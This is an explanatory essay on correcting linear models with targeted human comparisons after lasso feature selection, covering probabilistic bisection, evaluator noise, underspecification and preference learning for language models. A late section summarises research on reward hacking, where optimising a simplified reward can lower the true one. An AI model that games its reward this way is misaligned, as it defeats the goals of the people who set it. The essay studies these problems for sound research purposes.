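# Correcting a learned model with human feedback in a few directions, compared with collecting more labels

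## The question and the ideas it rests on

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples paired with answers, such as products with the number of units sold or medical scans with doctors' diagnoses. These answers contain errors, so the model can be wrong in ways its users care about. The usual remedy is to collect more answers of the same kind. A newer proposal is to ask people about only the few respects in which the model is likely to be wrong, usually by having them choose the better of two options.

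Suppose the developers of a learned model can pay for N more human answers. They can have people label randomly drawn examples with a number or a class, or they can choose a few directions in which to change the model and ask for judgments about those alone. The question is which option brings the model closer to the one its users want. Cao and Bayati (2024) pose the question this way in *A Probabilistic Approach for Alignment with Human Comparisons* and answer it for linear models. Their two-stage method uses labels to find the few directions and comparisons to correct the model along them.

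### Terms

A *label* is a direct answer for one example, given with some error. The standard deviation of that error is the label noise, σ. A *comparison* is a judgment of which of two outputs or predictions is better. Each counts here as one human answer, although a comparison may take seconds where a label takes minutes, or it may need an expert whose time is expensive.

A model with d adjustable numbers, called parameters, is a point in a space of d dimensions. A *direction* is a way of moving that point, with a single number setting how far it moves. For example, one direction raises a single coefficient, and another raises one coefficient while lowering a second in fixed proportion. Directions can also be defined in a model's internal representation, which is the set of numbers it computes between input and output. A *subspace* is the set of all changes that can be made by combining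 a few chosen directions. The proposal depends on the number of chosen directions, s, being much smaller than d.

*Misalignment* here means the gap between the learned model and the intended one. In writing on AI safety, the word often refers to a system with the wrong goals. In the linear theory, the gap is the distance between the two models' parameter vectors. *Sample complexity* is the number of human answers needed to bring that distance below ε with a stated probability, which Cao and Bayati write as 1 − δ. Closeness in parameters is a demanding target because different parameter vectors can give the same prediction on any one input, so a model can look right on every case someone checks and still be far from the intended one.

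### Underspecification

A model can fit its data well and still be wrong, partly because of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that were not used in training. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, where the solutions fill a subspace and the equations give no basis for choosing among them.

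The simplest case D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. A standard model of infection has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. Growth of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.7 with D = 2 and β = 0.3 with D = 10. At the peak, the first pair of values has about 4.5% of the population infected at once, and the second about 30%. More early case counts would sharpen the estimate of the growth rate but would not distinguish between the two pairs. Finding out how long patients stay infectious would, because it adds information in the direction the counts leave open. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists constrain their real models in this way, with data on viral dynamics and on people's contacts.

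The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, identical except for the random seed that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The copies' accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images, but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of them. The training images had not determined how the classifier should treat pixelation, so its treatment depended on the random seed.

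Noise in the labels makes the ambiguity worse, at least on tabular data. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, show that when a dataset is noisier, a larger share of the models under consideration perform about equally well. This is partly because of how analysts respond to noise. As *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) retells the argument, label noise makes the measured loss vary more between samples, which leads analysts towards simpler classes of model, where good models make up a larger share. The 2024 paper adds that it is easy to construct datasets with extremely few good models, so noisy labels do not guarantee a wide choice.

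In a recent example from finance, where noise is severe, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks of four designs to forecast how much share prices would swing the next day. They trained each design with three different optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training. *Same Error, Different Function* reports no statistically detectable difference in forecast error for 59 of the 66 pairings among the twelve systems. When two models were trained with different optimizers but the same starting parameters and data order, the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of the typical forecast error, while their predictions differed by 5 to 17% of it. These differences are modest compared with the noise, but they changed which shares a portfolio built on the forecasts would trade.

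There may still be many open directions. In a linear model with 1,000 parameters, 400 examples leave at least 600 dimensions undetermined. The claim that only a handful of directions matter therefore needs a further assumption. Cao and Bayati assume sparsity, meaning that only s of the d coefficients are nonzero.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from another kind of failure. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict the diagnosis in that archive, so the wrong model fit the data better, and more labels from the same archive would only have reinforced it. A comparison could help there too, but for a different reason, because it would add information that no number of those labels could provide.

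### A price coefficient with the wrong sign

Cao and Bayati motivate their method with a demand model, in which a noisy fit can predict that customers will buy more of a product when its price rises. A small calculation shows how easily this happens.

Suppose a shop's sales fall by 0.5 units when the price rises by one standard deviation, so the true effect of price on demand is −0.5. The shop estimates this effect from 400 labels whose noise has a standard deviation of σ = 20 units. If the price feature has unit variance and is uncorrelated with the other features, the standard error of the estimate is about σ/√n = 20/√400 = 1. The estimate is positive whenever its error exceeds 0.5, which is half a standard error. If the error is normally distributed, there is about a 31% chance of this happening, and the shop would then wrongly conclude that raising the price increases sales.

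Collecting more labels fixes this, but slowly. With 1,600 labels, the standard error is 0.5 and the chance of a wrong sign is 16%. With 6,400, that chance falls to about 2%. Estimating the coefficient to within 0.1 of its true value with 95% confidence would take roughly 154,000 labels.

An economist can say whether demand rises or falls with price without looking at data, but that answer gives only the sign of the effect, not whether it is −0.5 or −3. It can also be wrong, since some luxury goods sell partly because they are expensive. An analyst who already holds a belief about the sign can add it to the regression as a constraint without asking anyone. Paying people to compare predictions makes most sense where they can recognise a better prediction but can't state the rule behind their judgment.

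### How people choose between two options

People also make mistakes when they compare, and any estimate of cost needs a model of those mistakes. Economists use the *random utility model*. Each option has a true utility u, the person perceives u plus a random error, and the person picks whichever option seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with scale γ, their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of picking the better option is

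P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−|u₁ − u₂| / γ)).

The evaluator noise γ measures how random the evaluator's choices are. As γ approaches zero, the evaluator almost always chooses the option with higher utility. When the two options have equal utility, each is equally likely to be chosen, whatever the value of γ.

In Cao and Bayati's setting, the options are two models' predictions for the same case, and a prediction's utility is the negative of its distance from the true value. Their example is a carmaker that wants to know what customers would pay for an electric car with given features. People asked for a figure outright round to $40,000 or $45,000 and anchor on prices they have seen lately. A manager avoids both habits by seeing only two predictions, $52,000 and $41,000, and saying which is more plausible. Suppose the true figure is $50,000 and γ is $3,000. The predictions miss by $2,000 and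 $9,000, so the gap in utility is $7,000 and the manager picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−7/3)), or about 91%. For predictions of $46,000 and $44,000, the gap is $2,000 and the probability falls to 66%.

Under Cao and Bayati's formula, how easy two predictions are to judge depends on the difference between their errors, so their claim that predictions far apart are easy to judge needs a qualification. If the true figure were $46,500, the predictions of $52,000 and $41,000 would both miss by $5,500, and the manager would be guessing.

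The model also makes a favorable assumption about its evaluators, which is that they don't share the same errors. Shared errors, unlike independent ones, don't average out when enough people answer. Cao and Bayati concede that a manager who misreads the car's range will also misread it in a comparison. They allow for personal bias by adding a constant to each perceived utility, but the constant cancels if one person applies it to both options. A shared preference for higher figures would not cancel and would consistently push the corrected model in one direction.

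### Comparisons in the training of language models

Much of the work on training language models from human preferences uses the same formula, named after Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Given a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, the probability that a person prefers y₂ to y₁ is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))), where r is a score whose units absorb the scale γ. Only the difference in score matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore show which response is better and roughly by how much, but not whether either is good. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that scores fitted to direct labels of individual responses do not have this limitation.

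*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the formula in the second of three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good responses. They then collect comparisons between pairs of responses and fit a reward model r, which scores outputs, to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Last, they train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs while staying near its starting point. They do this by maximising the average of r(x, y) minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method from 2023, needs no separate reward model. A response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model, and developers adjust the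 language model until these scores fit the recorded preferences. In their standard forms, both methods learn from comparisons gathered across many prompts, without choosing each pair to resolve a particular uncertainty about the model.

Comparisons gathered that way can leave a model underspecified, just as labels can. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks and sizes, varying only the random seeds. On familiar data, the models performed almost equally well. The largest ones that judged summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models pretrained with different seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidate responses was best. The models were small by present standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, but the disagreement persisted as size increased within that range. Any advantage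 comparisons have in Cao and Bayati's method must therefore come partly from which directions the questions target.

### Three possible sources of saving

If a few targeted comparisons beat many random labels, the advantage can come from three sources, and it is easy to attribute it to the wrong one.

One source of savings is the smaller number of dimensions. With uncorrelated features of unit variance, ordinary regression needs about σ²d/ε² labels to estimate the whole parameter vector to within a typical distance ε of the truth. For σ = 20 and ε = 1, that is 400 labels per parameter, so 40,000 for 100 parameters and 2,000 for five. Anyone who knows the five directions gets this saving from labels alone, without any comparisons. Methods such as the lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, get much of it without knowing the directions in advance. In the bound that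 Cao and Bayati cite for the lasso, the number of labels grows with s but only logarithmically with d. The fair baseline for targeted comparisons is therefore a regression that already exploits sparsity.

Another idea is to ask people to compare two predictions, which is easier than giving a label. One comparison may carry more usable information than one label, but only if the person has knowledge that the labels lack. In the price example, coefficients of −0.5 and +0.5 give predictions one unit apart for a product priced one standard deviation above average. If an evaluator's only evidence is a single recorded sale, with noise of 20 units, and they pick whichever prediction is nearer to it, they will be right 51% of the time. So turning a label into a comparison adds no information by itself. How σ and γ relate in practice has to be measured, and Cao and Bayati express the trade-off in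 what they call the label-noise-to-comparison-accuracy (LNCA) ratio.

The remaining one is the freedom to choose each question based on earlier answers. If the price coefficient lies between −4 and 4, and an evaluator can say without error whether it is above or below any proposed value, placing it within 0.1 takes 39 questions when they are fixed in advance at intervals of 0.2. The same evaluator needs to answer only six questions of the same kind when each one is about the middle of the remaining range, and the first of the six is the question about the sign. Examples to label can also be chosen adaptively, as in active learning, which in some noise-free problems needs far fewer labels than random sampling. The six questions also require an evaluator who can tell an effect of −0.5 from one of −0.7, which for the product above is a difference of 0.2 units in predicted sales.

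An experiment that tests targeted comparisons against labels on random examples changes all three at once. If the comparisons do better, finding out why requires further trials, such as one with labels confined to the same few directions or one with comparisons on random pairs.

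## Finding the few directions, and errors that lie outside them

The two-stage method needs a list of directions before people can make comparisons. Cao and Bayati reason that labels too noisy to determine the size of each coefficient may still show which coefficients differ from zero. Whether the method is worth using depends heavily on how many labels it takes to identify those coefficients and on what happens when the list is wrong.

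### How the lasso selects features

The lasso picks the coefficients θ that minimise

(1/2n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ·θ)² + λ Σ |θⱼ|.

The first sum measures how badly the model fits the n labelled examples. The second adds up the absolute values of the d coefficients, weighted by λ. If the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, each fitted coefficient is the ordinary regression estimate moved towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 1, an estimate of −3.2 becomes −2.2, and an estimate of 0.4 becomes 0. The features with nonzero coefficients go on the list.

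The penalty has to be large enough to remove coefficients that are only noise. Suppose the shop from the price example records 100 features, of which five affect sales, and σ is again 20. Each estimate has a standard error of 20/√n. Among the 95 irrelevant features, the largest estimate will typically lie about three standard errors from zero by luck alone (for d features, the figure is roughly √(2 log d)), so λ must be about that large. A relevant coefficient has to clear this threshold by a similar margin, or noise may drag it under. The smallest relevant coefficient, β, must therefore be about 2√(2 log d) standard errors in size, which gives a rule of thumb for the number of labels:

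n ≈ 8σ² log d / β².

If the effect size β is 2 units, the shop needs about 3,700 labels. On average, 0.2 irrelevant features will still get onto the list, and a relevant feature with an effect of 2 has roughly a 0.1% chance of being left off. Halving β quadruples the number of labels needed, while going from 100 to 10,000 features only doubles it.

Cao and Bayati prove a bound that scales in the same way, as σ²(log d + log(1/δ))/β², where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Its constants are much larger, though. Even for perfectly uncorrelated features, the bound has 512 where the rule of thumb has 8, so the shop would need about 233,000 labels. Ordinary regression on all 100 features comes within a typical distance of 1 with 40,000 labels. The bound is therefore useful for seeing how the number of labels needed grows, but not for deciding how many to collect.

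It also rests on conditions that real data may not meet. The most restrictive, called mutual incoherence, limits how well the relevant features can predict an irrelevant one. When each irrelevant feature is regressed on the relevant ones, the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to less than 1. Suppose advertising and shelf space both raise sales, while a shop's floor area has no effect of its own but equals 0.6 times advertising plus 0.6 times shelf space plus some noise. A coefficient of 1 on floor area then has roughly the same effect on the prediction as coefficients of 0.6 on each of the other two, which add up to 1.2. Using floor area therefore incurs a smaller penalty, and the lasso is liable to select it however many labels there are.

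The relevant features must also not be near-copies of each other, like a price before and after tax, and every relevant coefficient must be at least β in size. Nobody can confirm the last condition from the labels, because a coefficient well below β looks much like noise. The right λ depends on σ, β and the correlations, which are also unknown, so in practice analysts choose λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on held-back data. Cao and Bayati do the same in their experiments and note that their guarantee does not automatically cover a λ chosen this way.

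### Why the final precision drops out of the label cost

The number of labels needed to find the relevant features does not depend on the final precision ε. Selection only determines whether each feature matters, and once there are enough labels to tell an effect of 2 from an effect of 0, more labels cannot improve a list that is already right. Estimating the coefficients does depend on ε. Even with the five relevant features known, cutting the typical distance from 1 to 0.1 raises the number of labels from 2,000 to 200,000, while finding the five features takes about 3,700 in either case.

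The saving therefore appears only when users want high precision. The shop can also use its 3,700 labels twice, first to select the five features and then to run an ordinary regression on them. That regression already gives a typical distance of about 0.74, so a shop that is satisfied with a distance of 1 doesn't need comparisons.

The guarantee doesn't apply to the example that motivates the method, a shop whose estimated price coefficient has the wrong sign, because such a shop must have too few labels. With as many labels as the bound requires, every selected coefficient lies within 3β/4 of its true value. The true value is at least β in size, so the estimate must have the right sign. If the true effect of price is −0.5, picking it out from 100 features takes about 59,000 labels by the rule of thumb. With that many labels, the standard error is 0.08 and the sign is no longer in doubt.

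The solution is to add directions from prior knowledge. An analyst who suspects that price matters can exempt it from the penalty, which adds it to the list without requiring more labels. Comparisons can then determine the sign and size of its effect.

Stage one also determines how wide a range the comparisons must search. Cao and Bayati search an interval that extends a distance β on either side of each lasso estimate. They also allow a smaller half-width, r, which replaces β in the label formula, so halving the interval quadruples the number of labels needed. With an evaluator who never errs, halving it saves only one comparison per direction. A narrow interval can still help when the evaluator struggles to choose between two candidates that are both far from the truth. Cao and Bayati recommend choosing r before collecting the stage-one labels, to minimize the combined cost of labels and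 comparisons.

### Spurious features and missed features

The list can include a feature that has no effect, or leave out one that does. Cao and Bayati point out that leaving out a feature that has an effect is far worse.

A spurious feature has a true coefficient of zero, and comparisons along its direction push the estimate towards zero, just as they would push it towards any other true value. Correcting the error therefore takes only some extra comparisons. The number depends on the accuracy-decay exponent κ, which describes how fast the accuracy of comparisons falls towards chance as the candidates near the truth. At κ = 0 accuracy does not fall, and at κ = 1 its margin above chance shrinks in proportion to the remaining error. Cao and Bayati estimate that each spurious feature requires about ε^(−2κ) comparisons, where ε is the error allowed for the whole model. A longer list of features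 also leaves less room for error in each coefficient. To keep the whole model within ε, each of k coefficients must come within ε/√k of its true value, so the total number of comparisons grows as k^(1+κ).

Comparisons move the model only along the directions on the list, so a missed feature keeps a coefficient of zero. If the lasso misses three features with true coefficients of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, more comparisons can't bring the model closer to the intended one than √(0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09), or about 0.71.

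A missed feature can also distort the coefficients that comparisons are meant to correct. The evaluator judges each prediction against the true value, which includes the effect of every feature, listed or not. Suppose a price increase of one standard deviation lowers sales by 0.5 units, an advertising increase of one standard deviation raises them by 1 unit, and the lasso has missed advertising. For a product one standard deviation above average in both, the combined effect is +0.5 units. A model without advertising predicts this product's sales best with a price coefficient of +0.5, so even an evaluator who makes no mistakes will move a correct coefficient of −0.5 to the wrong sign.

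Cao and Bayati therefore advise selecting generously. They suggest a milder lasso penalty, or an elastic net, which adds a small penalty on squared coefficients and tends to keep correlated features together. If the shop lowers its threshold from three standard errors to two, it will select about four irrelevant features along with the five relevant ones. It then needs only about 2,500 labels, instead of 3,700, to keep an effect of 2 just as reliably. But the number of comparisons it needs nearly doubles at κ = 0 and more than triples at κ = 1. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a comparison costs, though the danger of missing a feature favors generous selection even when the total costs are about equal.

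### Patterns in a matrix

A subspace can also come from a low-rank matrix, which is Cao and Bayati's other example. Suppose a retail chain wants to predict sales of 100 products in each of 100 stores. The table has 10,000 entries, but a few patterns may account for them, such as cold drinks selling well in southern stores. The matrix is a sum of s terms, wᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where uᵢ contains a score for each product, vᵢ contains a score for each store, and wᵢ is the strength of the pattern. An analyst estimates the patterns from labels by trace regression, which fits a whole matrix of coefficients at once, and then uses comparisons to adjust only the strengths. With two patterns, the analyst has to determine 394 numbers from labels and refines two with comparisons.

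Cao and Bayati analyze only the sparse case, and its main advantage does not carry over to estimated patterns, because a list of features can be exactly right while an estimated pattern is always slightly off. The error typically shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. If a pattern has strength 10 and its estimated direction is 5 degrees off, no choice of strength brings the model closer than 10 × sin 5°, or about 0.87. Coming within 0.1 requires a direction accurate to about 0.6 degrees. The number of labels needed to find the subspace therefore depends on ε and grows as 1/ε², as in ordinary estimation. The same difficulty arises when estimating directions from the path of a model's parameters during training, from a language model's internal representation or from the answers of many users.

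### Cheap feedback that leaves a small correction

Cao and Bayati assume that labels are right on average. Cheap feedback on language models often isn't. For example, raters tend to prefer longer answers even when the longer answers are less informative. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024) ask when a large amount of such proxy feedback can still reduce the amount of expert feedback a model needs.

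In an example about medical advice, student doctors supply many judgments and experienced doctors supply few. Two patients, both students in their twenties, report morning headaches. The student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be a sign of a tumour and orders a blood test. A model trained on the pooled judgments imitates the student doctors because they supplied more of them. Even with unlimited feedback from the student doctors, who are the proxy here, the model would learn only the proxy's policy, the rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

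The student doctor is right that the two patients belong together. Zhu and colleagues build their main condition on this kind of agreement, requiring the proxy to give two prompts the same distribution of responses exactly when the expert does. The condition would fail if the student also gave the same advice for evening headaches, which the expert treats differently. A model trained on the student's judgments could then represent both kinds of headache identically, and a later correction that uses only this representation could not separate them.

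The proxy must also give every distribution of responses that the expert gives, even if it gives some of them to the wrong prompts. A student who never orders an ECG for anyone breaks this condition, and the part of the model that turns its internal representation into responses then never learns to recommend one.

Two more technical conditions must also hold. First, a small number of values, D, must be enough to describe the proxy's response distributions. This is a strong requirement, since with k tokens and responses of up to l tokens, the space of all distributions has on the order of kˡ dimensions, though only a tiny part of it is valid medical advice. Second, when the proxy responds similarly to two prompts, the expert must too. A student who gets dosages slightly wrong satisfies this condition, but if nearly identical advice from the student corresponds to very different advice from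 the expert, the correction has to make sharp jumps, which take many expert judgments to learn. Zhu and colleagues say that developers cannot assume the second condition holds for crowd workers hired online or for raters who may be adversarial.

When all four conditions hold, the expert's policy equals the proxy's policy with one extra component, an adapter, in the middle. The developers first use proxy comparisons to train an encoder, which turns a prompt into a D-dimensional representation, and a decoder, which turns that representation into responses. They then freeze both and use expert comparisons to train the adapter between them. In the headache example, the adapter learns to map the representation that led to "painkillers" to the one that leads to "blood test".

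In slides for the 2025 conference version, Zhu and colleagues replace two of the conditions with a single looser one, that the expert's responses to two prompts differ by at most a constant multiple of the difference between the proxy's. The proxy's responses may now differ where the expert's don't, but they must still differ wherever the expert's do. The lasso has the same asymmetry, with spurious features in place of unneeded differences between responses. This also suggests recruiting raters who notice everything that should affect a recommendation, even if they are wrong about what to recommend.

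The promised saving is less certain. The adapter is a function of D variables, which is much harder to learn than the s separate numbers in Cao and Bayati's sparse model. Zhu and colleagues prove that a number of expert comparisons growing roughly as (C√D/ε)^D is enough, where C is a constant. If ε is 0.1 and the problem's other constants are 1, their expression comes to about 660,000 for D = 1 and 2.7 billion for D = 2, up to a constant factor. Without proxy feedback, the exponent is the much larger dimension of a general-purpose embedding of the prompts. Both expressions are upper bounds on the comparisons needed, so the smaller bound with the proxy does not prove that learning without it needs more.

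The calculation also assumes that the first stage has recovered the encoder and decoder exactly. The 2024 preprint has no experiments. The slides add an example with three possible responses, in which the proxy's log-probabilities are the expert's divided by five and D is 1. This rater ranks the responses as the expert does but chooses among them more randomly, which is a much milder fault than the student doctor's.

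### Noticing an error outside the subspace

The usual check on held-out labels, measuring the model's mean squared error, is a weak way to detect a missing feature. Suppose the shop's model has missed a feature with an effect of 2 units. Its mean squared error on new examples is then 404, where a perfect model would have 400. Even if the shop knew the noise level exactly, it would need more than 120,000 held-out labels to detect the difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. Testing for the missing feature directly takes far fewer. If the shop suspects advertising, it can check whether the model's errors rise or fall with advertising, which takes about 800 labels. If it has no particular feature in mind and must test all the omitted ones, it needs roughly 3,700 labels, as many as selection needed in the first place.

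Some errors stay hidden no matter how many labels we collect from the same source, as with the early case counts in an epidemic. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that preference data has the same problem, since many different reward models can fit even unlimited feedback. A held-out set helps only if it contains cases that the original data lacked, such as D'Amour and colleagues' pixelated images.

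If there are more comparisons than the correction needs, disagreement among them can reveal a problem. In the example of the missed advertising feature, comparisons on a heavily advertised product favour a price coefficient of +0.5, while comparisons on a product with average advertising favour −0.5. Such a disagreement means that something is missing, or that the evaluator's bias varies between products. Cao and Bayati's practical procedure doesn't allow this check in a single round, because it evaluates s cases to determine s coefficients, and some set of coefficients will always fit them exactly. They do allow further rounds on different cases. If the rounds gave clearly different coefficients, an analyst would have reason to go back to stage one.

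How much a missed direction matters also depends on how the model is used. An omission that barely affects predictions can do serious damage once a system chooses actions to maximise the model's output. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse et al. (2022) call a simplified reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They show that leaving terms out of the true reward usually does not produce an unhackable one. If a system may adopt any policy, including randomised ones, a simplified reward is unhackable only in the trivial case where it or the true reward is constant. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the system is limited to a finite set of policies.

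Optimising a flawed reward can also help to expose its errors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents PBRR, a method that uses preferences to learn a correction to a human-written reward function. Its preference queries compare the behaviour that the flawed reward produces with that of a reference policy. Within the preference budgets tested, PBRR matched or beat every alternative in every environment, and it needed less data than learning a reward function from scratch. The reference policy did not have to perform well, as long as it gave a useful contrast.

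## Correcting the model along one direction, then along several

Once the analyst has a list of directions, they need to find one number for each, such as the effect of price on sales. Cao and Bayati search for this number by repeatedly halving an interval, using a version of bisection that tolerates wrong answers from the evaluator. The method is easiest to follow when the evaluator is always right.

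### Bisection with a perfect evaluator

Suppose the true value t* lies between −1 and 1, and the analyst wants to know it to within ε = 0.01. The analyst shows the evaluator two candidates equally spaced around the midpoint, 0, say −0.1 and +0.1. The better candidate is the one nearer t*, so the analyst can tell from the evaluator's choice whether t* is above or below 0. The analyst then discards the half of the interval that doesn't contain t* and asks again at the new midpoint.

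If t* is 0.37, the midpoints are 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125, 0.34375 and 0.359375. After those seven comparisons, t* must lie between 0.359375 and 0.375, so the midpoint of that interval is within 0.01 of t*. In general, finding t* to within ε in an interval from −β to β takes log₂(β/ε) comparisons, rounded up, so ten times the precision takes three or four more comparisons.

One wrong answer ruins this search because the analyst never returns to a discarded half. An evaluator who is right 90% of the time has only a 48% chance of getting seven answers in a row right.

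### Shifting probability instead of discarding halves

Probabilistic bisection, which dates to Horstein's 1963 work on sending messages through a noisy channel, keeps a probability density over the whole interval without discarding any part of it. The density can start out uniform or reflect what the labels already suggest about the coefficient. The analyst asks whether the coefficient is higher or lower than the median of the density, the point with half the probability on each side. If the answer is "higher", the analyst multiplies the density above the median by 2p and the density below it by 2(1 − p). If the answer is "lower", the analyst swaps the two factors. The update weight p, between one half and one, reflects how much the analyst trusts an answer.

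Suppose the density is uniform on [−1, 1], with height 0.5, and the update weight is 0.7. The analyst asks at 0 and the answer is "higher". The density rises to 0.7 above 0 and falls to 0.3 below it, so the upper half now holds 70% of the probability. The new median is the point with probability 0.5 above it, which is 1 − 0.5/0.7, or about 0.29.

If the next answer is "higher" again, the median moves to 0.49. If it is "lower", the median moves back to 0.08, and the probability of the region below 0 rises to 42%. A wrong answer therefore means asking some further questions, but it doesn't rule out the true value.

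Asking at the median is so informative because the analyst considers both answers equally likely there. *Near-Optimal Target Learning With Stochastic Binary Signals* reports that Waeber and colleagues showed in 2011 that, if errors are equally likely in both directions, this question reduces the density's entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, at least as much on average as any other single question. A perfect answer removes one bit. An answer with a 90% chance of being right removes 0.53 bits on average, and one with a 70% chance removes 0.12. Narrowing an interval of length 2 to one of length 0.02 takes 6.6 bits, so the three evaluators would need very roughly 7, 13 and 56 answers.

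If the accuracy of the answers stays constant, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of answers. *Probabilistic Bisection Algorithm Provably Achieves Exponential Convergence* proves this and notes that even binary search with perfect answers converges no faster than exponentially. Noise changes how fast the error shrinks, but the decay is still exponential.

### Repeating a question until the tally is clear

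In Cao and Bayati's setting, the evaluator's accuracy varies with how far the midpoint between the two candidates is from the true figure. In the earlier example, a manager with evaluator noise γ of $3,000 judges predictions for an electric car whose true figure is $50,000. Suppose the two candidates are always $10,000 apart. When the midpoint is $44,000, the manager chooses between $39,000 and $49,000, which miss by $11,000 and $1,000, and is right 97% of the time. When the midpoint is $49,000, the candidates miss by $6,000 and $4,000, and the manager is right only 66% of the time. When the midpoint is $50,000, both miss by $5,000 and the manager can only guess.

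The search therefore moves directly toward the questions that the evaluator answers least accurately. If the analyst kept updating with a weight of 0.7 after every answer, answers barely more accurate than coin flips would count as fairly good evidence, and the density could narrow around a wrong value.

Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, deal with this by repeating each question until the answers clearly favour one side, and Cao and Bayati adopt their solution. The analyst counts +1 for each "higher" and −1 for each "lower", and keeps a running tally. The question ends when, after m answers, the tally is at least

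√(2m · ln((m + 1)/η))

away from zero in either direction. The analyst then treats the winning side as a single answer and updates the density once.

The boundary has to grow because even a tally of coin flips typically ends up about √m from zero after m flips. The boundary grows slightly faster than √m, so the probability that coin flips ever cross it is at most η. If the evaluator is even slightly better than chance, the tally drifts in proportion to m and must eventually cross. Statisticians call this a *power-one test* because it detects any real difference with probability one. The probability that it picks the wrong side is at most η/2. With η = 0.5, each settled question is right at least 75% of the time, so an update weight of 0.7 is conservative.

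The drawback is the number of repeats. Call the evaluator's *edge* the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one. After m answers, the tally has drifted by about m times the edge, while chance has moved it by about √m. The drift stands out once m is well above 1/edge², so an edge one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many repeats. For the manager, with η = 0.5, the boundary gives these approximate figures:

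| Distance of the midpoint from the truth | Share of right answers | Answers needed to settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 97% | 6 |
| $1,000 | 66% | 100 |
| $100 | 52% | 19,000 |

A better boundary would help only a little. Frazier and colleagues note that even the best possible tests need about 1/edge² answers, times a factor that grows more slowly than theirs, and depend on constants that are hard to compute.

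If a question falls almost exactly on the truth, repeating it might never settle the answer. Cao and Bayati therefore cap the number of repeats, setting the cap high enough that any question more than ε from the truth would very probably have been settled by then. If the tally still hasn't crossed the boundary, the analyst concludes that the midpoint is close enough and returns it. The whole procedure returns a point within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ.

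But to choose the cap, the analyst has to know how quickly the evaluators' accuracy drops as the midpoint approaches the truth. An analyst who overestimates their accuracy will set the cap too low and may stop at a midpoint that is still far from the truth.

The repeats must also be independent. One manager who hears the same question 100 times will mostly give the same answer, so 100 independent repeats would take closer to 100 managers. If they all prefer the higher figure, treating it as $1,000 more accurate than it is, the two candidates seem equally good when the midpoint is $50,500, and the search ends there however many people answer. Cao and Bayati's guarantee does not cover the version in their crowdfunding experiment, because it updates the density after every comparison, without the repeats.

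### How many comparisons one direction takes

The total is the number of different midpoints multiplied by the number of repeats at each. The number of midpoints grows only as log(1/ε) + log(1/δ), because each settled question shifts the density by a fixed factor.

If accuracy stays above some floor higher than one half, however close the midpoint is to the truth, then the number of repeats is also limited. The total is logarithmic in 1/ε, apart from a factor that grows even more slowly. Such a floor exists where something jumps at the true value. Frazier and colleagues give the example of finding an edge in an image, where points just on either side of the edge may look quite different.

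Without a floor, the total number of repeats depends on the accuracy-decay exponent κ. At a distance r from the truth, the evaluator's edge is at least about c·r^κ, where c is larger for sharper evaluators, so a question at distance ε takes about 1/(c²ε^(2κ)) repeats. The earlier questions add little to the total. If each round halves the distance and κ = 1, each round takes four times as many repeats as the one before, so the last round accounts for about three quarters of the total. Cao and Bayati multiply the number of midpoints by the cap, which is cruder but gives the same order, ε^(−2κ), up to logarithmic factors.

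Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes a few more rounds at κ = 0, ten times as many comparisons at κ = 0.5, and a hundred times as many at κ = 1. The same cut would also take a hundred times as many labels, so at κ = 1 bisection loses the advantage it has with a perfect evaluator.

Cao and Bayati argue that κ should be at most 1. Someone who knew only one noisy record of the outcome, and chose whichever candidate was nearer to it, would achieve κ = 1, and a person with real knowledge ought to do better. But their own leading model of the evaluator, in which people judge a prediction by its distance from the truth, also gives κ = 1, as they show in an appendix. Once the midpoint's distance from the truth is less than half the gap between the two candidates, the difference between the candidates' errors is twice that distance, so it shrinks in proportion to the remaining error.

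κ is lower only if people are more sensitive to small differences than this. With κ = 0.5, for example, moving the midpoint 100 times closer to the truth reduces the perceived difference only tenfold. Whether people are this sensitive has to be measured, and Cao and Bayati's one estimate of κ from human answers, in a dot-counting task, is about 0.33.

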